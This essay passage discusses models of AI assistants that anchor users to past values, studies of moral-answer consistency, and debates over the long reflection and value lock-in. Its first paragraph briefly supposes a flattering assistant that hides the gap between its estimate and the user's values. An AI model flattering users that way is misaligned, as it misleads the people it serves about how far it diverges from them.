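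In the first two rows, Omar's lag triples but the assistant's estimate is no further from his values than before, so he has no more reason to distrust the assistant. In the model, people delegate less when an assistant's estimate differs from their values. With the paper's default settings, Omar would delegate about 82% of the time in both rows. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. A flattering assistant would make it worse by hiding some of the distance between its estimate and his values.

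They prove in Theorem 4.1 that, with one user and one assistant in an environment that moves at a constant speed, the total long-run error strictly increases with *a* for every *a* above zero. The error is an average of the user's and the estimate's squared distances from the environment, weighted by how much the user delegates. Both distances grow with *a* while the weights stay the same, so the average grows too. In Omar's case, the error rises from about 0.08 to 0.22.

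The theorem is less surprising than it sounds. The paper calls *a* "alignment strength", but acknowledges in a footnote that it could be seen as a type of influence. In the basic model, this influence only draws people towards their own past. The assistant can't point out a mistake or remind someone of a commitment they would be glad to have kept, so people do best with as little of its influence as possible.

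It is also uncertain how strong the pull would be in real life. The paper cites an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy, and another in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. Both are good evidence that AI can move people towards a view it argues for, but neither measured whether an assistant that imitates its user draws that person back to their earlier views.

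### Delay in the simulations

The simulations add back the social influence and random exploration. By default, they follow 1,000 people, each with an assistant. Each person's values have 60 dimensions, 40 shared by everyone and 20 specific to their group. When the environment changed gradually, people with a stronger pull ended up further from it and worse off. When it changed suddenly, they took longer to regain 90% of their earlier wellbeing. Recovery times rose sharply where *a* was above 0.25 and *l* was below 0.1.

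In one run, the environment made an extreme jump at step 30, and the run ended at step 150. People whose assistants had a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly. Those with a pull of 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using their assistants heavily. Tomašev and colleagues describe this second group as trapped, but their appendix proves that in the basic model every such displacement eventually dies away. With the default learning rates, and ignoring noise, the remaining distance halves roughly every 30 steps under the weaker pull and every 90 under the stronger one, so the second group was probably still recovering when the run ended. For someone with a limited lifespan, though, such a long delay may not differ much from permanent lock-in.

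If everyone faces the same environment, friends don't speed up the average recovery. Social influence only spreads values that people already hold, so it doesn't change the average.

The paper's main remedy is an assistant whose pull weakens when the user is far from the environment and returns to normal once they have caught up. In the simulations, this worked badly if the assistant updated its estimate of the user's values slowly, because the estimate was still near the old values when the pull returned, and it dragged people back towards them. It worked better if the assistant also learned faster during the change. The researchers warn that rapid adjustment could make a real system swing back and forth. They also acknowledge that a real assistant would need a substitute for the distance between the user and the environment, which nobody can measure directly. Whoever chose the substitute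 would be deciding which changes in Omar should weaken the assistant's pull.

### Whether the environment deserves to be followed

In the model, the environment determines which values are best to have. That is plausible for gentleness at work, where a manager does better if he shares his colleagues' expectations. Suppose instead that Omar's company is becoming more tolerant of lying to customers, and managers who go along with it get promoted. His assistant, trained on his old letters, keeps drafting honest ones. With the same numbers, he is 0.3 behind the new custom with the assistant's pull and 0.1 behind without it. Under the model, the larger distance is a greater loss, but most people would be glad that he was slow to change.

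Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They give the erosion of human rights protections as an example of harmful change, and accept that a strong attachment to past preferences might protect people in such a case. Their result therefore shows the disadvantage of lag if the newer values are better, but not whether they are. Bob's and Diana's identical scores raised the same difficulty.

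The problem is easier to see in an extension of the model that lets the environment partly follow people's average values, as institutions often follow public opinion. Suppose institutions respond at a rate of 0.1, outside pressure pushes the environment by 0.01 per step, and Omar's other numbers apply to everyone. The environment then moves at 0.005 per step if assistants exert no pull and at 0.0025 if they do. The researchers call this double stagnation. Yet with the pull, people are only 0.075 behind the environment, compared with 0.3 when it moved independently of them. They look better adapted because they have slowed the environment they are adapting to. To call this stagnation, we need a reason to think the lost change would have been an improvement, and the distance between people and their environment doesn't provide one.

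The researchers also connect their theorem to Pettigrew's weighing of past, present and future selves. They say an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones. This describes the assistant fairly, but the theorem doesn't show that Pettigrew would object to the result, because it measures distance from the environment, not what Omar's future selves would want. Since Pettigrew gives less weight to selves with distant values, he might let today's Omar resist becoming a liar.

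### Changing an answer or changing one's mind

In the worked example, fast updating seemed to have no downside because the assistant could read Omar's values exactly. A real assistant has to infer a person's values from what they say and do, and people don't always give the same answer twice. Vijay Keswani and colleagues at Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities measured how often people's moral answers change. They released their paper, *Moral Change or Noise?*, in November 2025 and published it at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

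*Moral Change or Noise?* asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain, their past drinking and their violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, the researchers analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The paper's extended version gives an average gap of about 45 hours between sessions, so even those who completed all five took only a little over eight days.

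When shown the same pair of patients repeatedly, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less so when the facts were more evenly divided.

These rates don't show how many people changed their minds. Suppose two people each see the same pair ten times. One picks the first patient five times, reconsiders, and picks the second patient the next five times. The other tosses a coin each time and happens to pick each patient five times. Both depart from their usual answer half the time, but only the first changed her mind.

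The researchers therefore also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions predicted the same choice for new pairs. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split people at the median on the steadiness of their answers and of their fitted models. Of these people, 147 were relatively steady on both measures, 153 were relatively unsteady on both, and the rest were relatively steady on only one.

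AI systems predicted the unsteady group's answers less accurately. Systems trained on a single person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. For a language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. In three of four tests, the personal systems also became less accurate for the unsteady group as time passed after training. This could mean that people were moving away from their earlier views, but it doesn't show that their new views were better.

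Keswani and colleagues don't claim they can tell from choices alone whether a change came from reflection or tiredness. For example, people with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They might have worked out what mattered to them, or been tired and taken shortcuts. The choices would look the same either way, so the researchers call for data about people's reasons.

They do argue that the changes were more than random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult and when they took longer to decide. This is weak evidence of reflection. Noise would also be concentrated in difficult pairs, because a moment's inattention is most likely to change an answer when the decision is close.

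All this counts against a rule that always follows a person's latest answer. Suppose someone's view never changes, but each time she is asked, she has a 20% chance of picking the wrong patient by mistake. An assistant that follows her latest answer will be wrong 20% of the time. One that follows the majority of her last five answers will be wrong about 6% of the time, if her mistakes are independent. But if she does change her mind, the second assistant will take longer to adjust. A high *l* reduces this lag but makes the assistant follow more mistakes, and no single setting suits both a person who is changing her mind and one who is making mistakes because she is tired.

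Following the latest answer also differs from giving the later self authority. The later Nora's claim to decide rests on a year of reading, but her latest answer may differ from the previous one only because she stayed up late. A sensible assistant would show her both answers and ask which she stands by, and why. The researchers suggest something similar for people who deliberate at length but answer inconsistently. If she says she pressed the wrong button, the assistant can discard that answer. If she says she no longer thinks past crimes should count, it should probably update immediately, even though she has said so only once.

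### Who would limit an assistant's influence

Asking people what they want can change what they want. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate but not when they read the equivalent death rate. Kanwal and Tran distinguish the actions an AI learns to take from the way it presents information and options. In their framework, designers and institutions control the presentation and are as responsible for its effect on users as they are for the AI's actions.

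One of their five limits on influence restricts how far an AI may move someone's preferences from where they would otherwise have gone. Omar's assistant never argues for bluntness, and his views keep moving in the same direction as before, so a simple ban on persuasion would not cover its effect on him. But its pull leaves him 0.2 further behind the environment than he would otherwise have been, and that difference counts as influence under this limit. This is an advantage over the ban, because holding a person back can be as much an interference as pushing him forward.

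The formula for the limit needs more work, though. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance at every step and compare the total with a fixed budget. If the budget were 10, Omar's assistant would use it up in 50 steps. So would a tutor who moved a pupil by 0.2 on the first day and then left her alone, because the formula counts that difference again at every later step. Any lasting change, even a welcome one, will therefore break the limit eventually. Kanwal and Tran also propose a second limit, meant to restrict how fast preferences shift, but as written it restricts the distance at each moment. A slow change would break it just as a sudden one of the same size would.

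Someone would have to choose the budget, the comparison and the date on which the person looks back and says whether they approve. The date alone could decide Nora's case. If she judged the reading list in March, before she reached the novel, she might approve of it because it still fit her altruism, whereas in December she would approve of it as an egoist. Kanwal and Tran sensibly want stricter requirements for systems with more influence, but they don't propose a body to set them or a way for users to challenge them.

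The companies that make AI assistants already give them values of their own. Tomašev and colleagues model this by adding a fixed set of developer values that pulls the assistant's estimate towards it. Suppose the estimate moves towards the developers' values and Omar's at the same rate, *a* and *w* are both 0.1, and the environment has stopped changing. Omar's values would then settle a third of the way from the environment to the developers' values. If the assistant followed only a record of his past values, he would eventually catch up with the environment, so the lasting gap comes from the developers' values and not from his earlier self.

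Users could instead set their own limits on how far an assistant may influence them. But if Nora set hers in January and couldn't change them, her altruistic January self would have a veto over that influence. If she could change them at any time, her egoistic December self could remove them. A waiting period would help with answers people give when they are tired, but it would do little about a lasting change of mind.

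## The long reflection and the rule of keeping options open

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a waiting period for humanity as a whole, called the *long reflection*, which might last for thousands of years. People would first cut the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to almost nothing, a condition Ord calls *existential security*. They would then take their time deciding what sort of future is worth having, and put off any enormous, irreversible step, such as settling the galaxy, until they were confident about it.

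MacAskill wants to wait because clever and conscientious people have been badly wrong before. In a 2018 interview he gave the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about morality and still defended slavery, on the grounds that some people needed it to live well. MacAskill expects that people today are making equally serious mistakes, which they would take with them if they spread to other stars now.

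In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, while MacAskill has mentioned ten thousand years and even a million. MacAskill thinks this is very little compared with how long civilisation could last. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same fraction as seven hours out of an eighty-year life, and seven hours isn't long to spend choosing a career. But a person who chooses a career goes on to have it, whereas about 400 generations would live and die during a ten-thousand-year reflection, nearly all of them waiting for the benefit of later people.

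The generation that starts the reflection approves the process, and the one that finishes it decides what to do. MacAskill would let AI systems offer arguments, but he thinks it would be reckless to tell them to work out what is right and then do it. In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, Joshua Stein explains the attitude behind this proposal, which is that later generations will probably have more insight than we do, so we should leave the future open enough for them to shape. The proposal therefore gives the later self the final say, but requires everyone to keep options open in the meantime.

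### Minimising lock-in

Ord suggests minimising lock-in as a guiding principle for this period, which means preserving our options. He adds in a note that some options threaten the others. If people can deliberately bring about their own extinction, they have an extra option, but using it would end all the rest, so there is a reason to close it. Ord says one might conclude that the only thing to lock in is the minimisation of lock-in.

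He thinks this principle is elegant but that people could probably do better. They could delay a dangerous option or require a large supermajority to use it, instead of abolishing it. This would prevent accidental extinction while allowing for the unlikely possibility that people later conclude, after much thought, that extinction would be for the best.

Under the principle, people would need enough confidence in their broad aims before each bold step, but they wouldn't have to finish reflecting before they did anything. They could build hospitals and change their tax laws without first deciding what gives life meaning.

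### Which options count

The principle is less neutral between different values than it sounds, because following it requires deciding what counts as an option, and counting options can't settle which kind matters. Suppose a government could make it possible to settle forty moons by building a launch site on an island, but would have to move the islanders to the mainland, where their language would die out within two generations. Building the site would add forty options if an option is a place where people could live. But if an option is a way of life, it would permanently remove one and might add few, since life could be much the same on all forty moons.

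Some options also seem not worth keeping. Bullfighting needs bulls, arenas and people who know how to do it, and might be hard to bring back once they were all gone. Whether a generation that let it disappear would have deprived its successors of anything depends on what one thinks of bullfighting.

Yudkowsky's calculation about ruling out one future in a hundred has the same difficulty, because someone must first divide the future into a hundred parts. A person who cares mostly about politics would divide it differently from a person who cares mostly about music.

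The principle still has some content. Extinction would prevent people from pursuing almost anything they now care about, so they can agree to avoid it without agreeing on much else. MacAskill similarly wants the reflection to begin with improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as more knowledge and a better ability to empathise. But present people have to use their present values to decide what belongs on that list. The earlier self therefore decides which conclusions must remain reachable, even though it can't veto the conclusion itself.

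### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows what people gain and risk by waiting. Suppose humanity can take one irreversible step. By present standards, the step has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10, so acting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting loses 1 but reveals whether the step is good, and people then take it only if it is. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, which is better than acting now.

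This assumes that the people who learn the answer will use it as present people would. Suppose there is a probability *d* that their values will have drifted so far that they take the step exactly when present people would call it bad. In that case, waiting is worth 0.4 × (−10) − 1 = −5. The expected value of waiting is then 5(1 − *d*) − 5*d*, or 5 − 10*d*, which beats acting now only if *d* is below 0.3.

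So present people who distrust their successors should apparently act at once, despite a 40% chance that they will regret it by their own standards. But the calculation calls the successors' choice a loss because present people would dislike it, and whether present people are right about that is the matter in dispute. Suppose instead that we score the case by the successors' values, which reverse every gain and loss except the cost of waiting:

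| | Acting now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Values stay the same | 2 | 5 |
| Values change, scored by present standards | 2 | −5 |
| Values change, scored by the successors' standards | −2 | 3 |

By the successors' standards, waiting is better however likely the change is. Present people could also be unsure whose standards are right. If they give each set a 50% chance of being right, then acting now is worth 0 and waiting is worth −1 if values change. Waiting is then better as long as *d* is below 0.75, a much looser limit than 0.3.

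Someone still has to estimate the odds, though. The altruistic Nora would have thought it very unlikely that an egoist's standards were better than hers, and the egoist would have thought the same about the altruist's. The example does show that a person can reasonably fear a change of values and still favour waiting, if she has some doubt about her own.

### The lock-in paradox

Leaving things alone doesn't keep every option open. If one country conquers the rest and imposes its ideology, it may close most options for good. MacAskill therefore thinks we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the *lock-in paradox*.

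He accepts the smaller lock-in. He argues that without any rules, competition between cultures would settle the future, and the ideologies that produced the strongest armies would suppress the others. A society can grow faster or have more children than its neighbours without being morally better. He would rather have views spread through reason, reflection and empathy. So he proposes protecting some forms of free speech, discouraging lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and allowing fairly free migration, because where people move is some evidence of where life is better. He also suggests that international rules might stop any one country from becoming populous enough to dominate the others.

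Ord deals with the paradox by weakening the lock. Like most constitutions, a commitment to avoid catastrophe could be very hard to overturn but not impossible. This leaves successors a way out if the commitment turns out to be a mistake, but a minority can block it for a long time, as happened under the Norwegian two-thirds rule.

Neither answer resolves the paradox. Free speech and migration are not neutral between all values, since a strict religious community might see both as threats to its survival. MacAskill can say that his rules only lock in a way of deciding. The community might reply that he chose that way of deciding and that the community would lose under it.

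### Enforcing it for ten thousand years

The long reflection also requires nearly everyone to comply. One group that launched self-replicating probes towards other galaxies could take an irreversible step for everybody, because no one could catch a fast enough probe with a long enough head start. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of such a breach each year. Over a thousand years, the chance of at least one breach is about 63%, and over ten thousand years it is nearly certain. To have a 90% chance of getting through ten thousand years without one, people would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 95,000.

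They could hardly do that without watching each other closely, which would make open debate harder because people who think the authorities might be listening will be more careful about defending unpopular views. People who expect too much control may try to leave early, and people who expect too much freedom may try to disarm dangerous groups before the reflection begins. Scientific research could make this worse by leading to new weapons that the authorities would have to keep secret.

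The economist Robin Hanson thinks the drawbacks of a long reflection would be far greater than its supporters admit. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that practically irreversible change is quite ordinary. Many small choices in the same direction can add up within a few decades to something enormously expensive to undo. The growth of car-dependent suburbs is perhaps an example. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war, which involves only a few weapons. It would mean controlling almost everything, and Hanson says that this really would deserve the name "world government".

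He also fears that the reflection might never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussion would get used to it, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and the reflection itself might have led that group to believe that change is dangerous.

Ord has replied that this criticism attacks a straw man. In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 essay by the researcher Wei Dai, he writes that he and MacAskill meant to delay only radical choices, such as spreading through the galaxy or building artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. They did not propose banning all new technology until someone had proved it safe.

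That answers much of Hanson's complaint about world government, but it still allows the smaller changes, which over thousands of years might change people's values more than any single technology. Supporters of the long reflection could accept this, since they want values to change through argument, but they would then also have to accept changes caused by fashion, advertising and the price of housing. The rule could prevent most of this drift only if it were strict enough to require an alarming amount of control.

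In a forum thread called *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one commenter thought that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction, or than letting economic pressure reshape human minds. Others said that Hanson simply didn't share their wish for a future that was good by present standards. They cited his book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy run by emulations of human brains, a future the commenters counted as drift. Hanson, apparently replying himself, said that he did have values, and that this future contained a great deal that he valued, probably more than today's world does. He would prefer it, without any constraints, to a reflection that never ended.

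### How long an institution could stay the same

MacAskill worries about lock-in mostly because of AI. People die and their successors bring new ideas, but an AI system can copy itself exactly onto new hardware, so a ruler might use AI to keep the same values in power indefinitely. In the review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) objects that living forever doesn't keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can outlast any of their members, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it goes out of date and stops working.

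Hanson's examples may be less reassuring than they look, because human organisations depend on human staff. A monastery can write down its rule, but each generation of monks has to interpret it, and some of them will want other things. If AI systems could do every job people do, an institution might avoid both problems. It could store its founders' values as a working mind instead of a text, with enough backup copies and error correction to preserve every detail for millions of years. When a new question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of that mind, brief it and ask it what to do.

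The wife of Parfit's young Russian had to work out for herself what her husband would have wanted at twenty-five. With such a copy, she could have woken his younger self and asked. The earlier self would still exist when the outcome arrived, so it could keep its veto for as long as the machines lasted.

The AI systems that did the daily work might still change as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could frequently reset them to an earlier state, or have several copies with different histories vote on each decision. Voting corrects random errors, just as taking the majority of a person's last five answers does, but it doesn't help if all the copies change their minds for the same reason. That reason may be a good argument. An institution that wanted to be certain of never changing would have to keep its AI systems from hearing good arguments, for example by banning some kinds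 of philosophy altogether.

It would also have to survive. Copies on several continents, and later on several planets, would protect it from natural disasters. If most of the world's powers had agreed to set it up and armed it, it could probably stop anyone on Earth from building a rival. It would remain vulnerable to a more powerful alien civilisation and, eventually, to running out of usable energy, but it might last for millions, perhaps trillions, of years before then.

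All this assumes that people will learn to give AI systems exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. The argument is also only that such an institution is possible, and people might not want one. Hanson doubts that a single power will get far enough ahead of the others to impose its values on everyone, and thinks MacAskill is much too confident about this. But if such an institution is possible, it matters for the paradox, because one built to protect the long reflection could use the same methods to outlast its purpose.

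Hanson makes a similar point about MacAskill's remedies. He thinks values may well converge in the long run if competition continues, but will converge much faster under a central power strong enough to restrain competition. He suspects that many people favour restraint because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He exempts MacAskill, who is less sure that currently popular values are the best ones, but says that MacAskill never considers the danger from the regulators.

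### Whether a quiet world would think well

The proposal assumes that people will reason better once they are safe and have plenty of time. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay that looks for ways the plan could fail, argues that they might reason worse. A tribe with foolish ideas about hunting goes hungry, and a firm that misunderstands its customers loses money. Engineering rewards people who follow a chain of logic to the end, a habit they can also use in philosophy. Without war, growth or new places to settle, ideas would face fewer such tests and might spread because they were fun to believe or helped people condemn their rivals. The essay adds that if the economy stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments to attack each other.

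This argument depends on reading the long reflection as hostile to growth. The essay admits that this is an interpretation, and Ord's account of the proposal doesn't support it. The argument is also stronger for beliefs than for values. People can learn from a famine that their theory of farming is wrong, but winning a war doesn't show that the winner's cause was just. Still, the argument is a fair warning about a long reflection in which people did little besides reflect.

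The essay also argues that two of MacAskill's rules conflict. He wants people to move freely because their choices show which societies are better to live in, but he also suggests a limit on any country's population. The most attractive countries might reach the limit first and have to turn people away, and migration would then no longer reflect their popularity. MacAskill compares the limit to laws against monopolies. But those laws mostly forbid unfair ways of getting a monopoly, and a company may keep a monopoly it won by making better products. A similar rule for countries would allow growth through immigration but not through conquest.

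In a comment on the essay, another writer on reflection pointed out that many people become altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world. If the reflection begins only after people have dealt with every emergency, those who grow up in it may never acquire that kind of commitment. The writer didn't say whether this would be good or bad, but it would be a change of values caused by the waiting, before anyone had heard an argument.

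### Commitments that expire

More recent proposals require less than a complete halt. In *Better Futures*, an essay series for the research group Forethought, MacAskill (2025) uses *viatopia* to mean a state of the world from which society can steer itself towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. Such a state would probably have very little risk of catastrophe, many moral views, many futures still open and a thoughtful way of making major decisions. The long reflection is one form it might take.

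The last essay in the series, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, suggests practical ways to keep options open. Governments could delay large-scale mining and settlement in space, because one country that seized the solar system's energy might outgrow all the others without using force. The restrictions could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Such a clause might meet little resistance now, while few people in government expect the question to arise soon.

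The essay also proposes that every major new law or institution include a date on which it lapses unless people vote to renew it. This is a milder version of Jefferson's nineteen-year rule, since it applies to new arrangements instead of to everything at once. The period could be measured in years, perhaps twenty, or in computation. If AI systems came to think a hundred times as fast as people, they would do two thousand years' worth of thinking in twenty calendar years, and a law about them could be badly out of date long before it expired.

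The countries behind Intelsat, the international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, first signed interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The first agreements were easier to sign because they were temporary, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Forethought thinks this method suits questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights to give AI systems and who should own resources in space.

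Unlike the Swedish and Norwegian votes, a renewal vote takes place after people have lived under the rule. As in Jefferson's scheme, the rule's supporters have to win the vote to keep it.

The proposal lets people renew a commitment indefinitely. Suppose an institution faces a renewal vote every twenty years and has a 95% chance of winning each one. Its chance of surviving two hundred years is about 60%. If it uses its power to raise its chance of winning each vote to 99.5%, its chance of surviving that long rises to about 95%, and the expiry date becomes a formality. An institution that controlled the police or the voters' AI advisers might do this quite easily.

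Its founders could limit the number of renewals, or require a bigger majority each time. Either rule would make it harder for any institution to become permanent, including a good one. A law protecting minorities would have to win every renewal vote, and with a 95% chance of winning each one, it would have a 40% chance of lapsing within two centuries. A later parliament could also repeal the limit on renewals, and a limit that no parliament could repeal would itself be a permanent commitment. So the expiry date is most useful where people can't yet tell which arrangement is better, and least useful for protections that vulnerable people rely on.

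### Correcting people before trusting them

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, thinks that the phrase "long reflection" makes the problem sound too easy because it suggests that people mainly need more time to think. In a post dated 24 July 2026, Dai argues that humans are too flawed to build extremely powerful technology, to oversee it, or to serve as the model for its values, and that fixing this will take a long process that may fail. The post lists eight flaws, including that people have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, and are easily led astray by flattery or a plausible philosophical argument. People with these flaws could reflect for a very long time and only become more confident of a mistake.

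Dai's hope rests on the progress that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made on such problems over a very long time. That progress may continue if people preserve the conditions for it and give nobody the power to derail it permanently. The "seemingly" is important because the charge of Whiggishness applies here too. One reader saw no mystery and not much progress. He thought technology had made it easier to behave decently and to expose bad behaviour, and that the way people treat animals showed how little had changed underneath.

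Ord replied that he agreed with so much of this that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing, since people would have to fix the flaws on the list during a long reflection. He added that they would also need scientific knowledge to understand the limits of what is possible and the tradeoffs between different routes. He wasn't entirely convinced by Dai's diagnosis, and said he wasn't sure how to turn the claim that humans are bad at philosophy into a meaningful statement. But he was very sympathetic to the position, and admitted that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of these flaws when he wrote his book.

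Ord and Dai disagree about what has to come first. Ord would deal with the current dangers and build good defences against new ones before settling down to think. Dai doubts that people can be secure until the correction is mostly finished. Even after dealing with every other danger, they might ruin the future as permanently as a war could, either by drifting into views they could never leave or by ending the process early because they were sure they had the answer.

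Ord conceded that such traps might exist and that his neat sequence was a simplification. He defended it by arguing that philosophy has made progress over the last three thousand years without any formal structure, often when very few people were free to think about it. He expects any traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He also doesn't want to set up a formal process, so he is less worried that a bad initial design would ruin the reflection.

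I would put more weight on Dai's worry than Ord does, at least where persuasion is concerned.

Dangerous ideas used to spread slowly, through preaching and print, and people could usually see what happened when one country tried them before another did. A persuasive argument can now reach most of the world in a day, so the slow spread of past traps is limited evidence about future ones.

Ord and Dai agree that people should do this work before anyone builds superintelligence. Ord said he had always imagined the reflection coming first, and thought MacAskill had too. But in his 2018 interviews, MacAskill described obedient AI systems running the economy and supplying moral arguments while people reflected. The order matters for drift because people who get most of their moral arguments from machines may end up with values instilled by the machines' designers.

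Another reader asked how anyone would know when humans were safe, and suspected that no one ever would. People living today wrote the list of flaws, so someone who disagrees with them may see correcting those flaws as damage. Dai counts it as a flaw that people care so much about status and give so little of it to careful philosophers. One reader replied that status is what motivates most people to do anything, and that a society might fall apart if its members stopped deferring to institutions. If he is right, successors without this flaw would be worse off, and they might be too satisfied with themselves to notice.

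A further exchange in the comments was about whether people should trust the result of a process they approve of. In the example, you spend a century looking for the prime factors of an enormous number by the best method available, and find only 2 and 7. A stranger then gives you another factor, which helps because you can easily check it by division. Next he hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. You are just as sure as before, and you would call this new information too. The example shows that a good process has to let in helpful influences and keep out harmful ones, and that you can't tell them apart by how convinced you feel.

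The person this was addressed to saw a difference between numbers and values. A number has the same factors whatever method anyone uses, but if there are no independent moral facts, a person's values may just be whatever comes out of a process she endorses. Nora can't test altruism against egoism with a calculation, so she can only look for particular errors that both her earlier and later selves would recognise, as Taylor suggested.

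### Anchoring the future to 2026

One commenter in the same discussion proposed a much more direct safeguard, which they called controversial. Humanity could commit now to letting the values of people in 2026 limit future changes, which would give the earlier self a veto. The commenter reasoned that if almost everyone later came to value something that people in 2026 actively hate, the most likely explanation would be that some all-consuming ideology had taken over.

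The commenter immediately objected that past civilisations that had done the same would probably have locked in the worship of God and the obedience of wives to their husbands, so the idea "clearly needs some work". Each of those civilisations could have given the same reason for its anchor, since many of its members would have thought that a world in which wives no longer obeyed had lost its mind.

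The commenter also made the milder suggestion that people avoid pushing any set of values to its limit and start with changes that almost nobody considers wrong. The examples were ending poverty, reversing climate change and replacing factory-farmed meat with plants that taste just as good, though the commenter doubted in a footnote that the last would get enough agreement. That doubt shows how much change the rule could block. If people may make only the changes that nearly everyone already accepts, animals will stay in factory farms until nearly everyone objects to factory farming.

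The anchor also wouldn't exclude everything its author meant it to exclude. Billions of people in 2026 believe that everyone ought to worship God, and many believe that wives should obey their husbands. Whoever wrote down the values of 2026 would have to decide how much weight to give their views.
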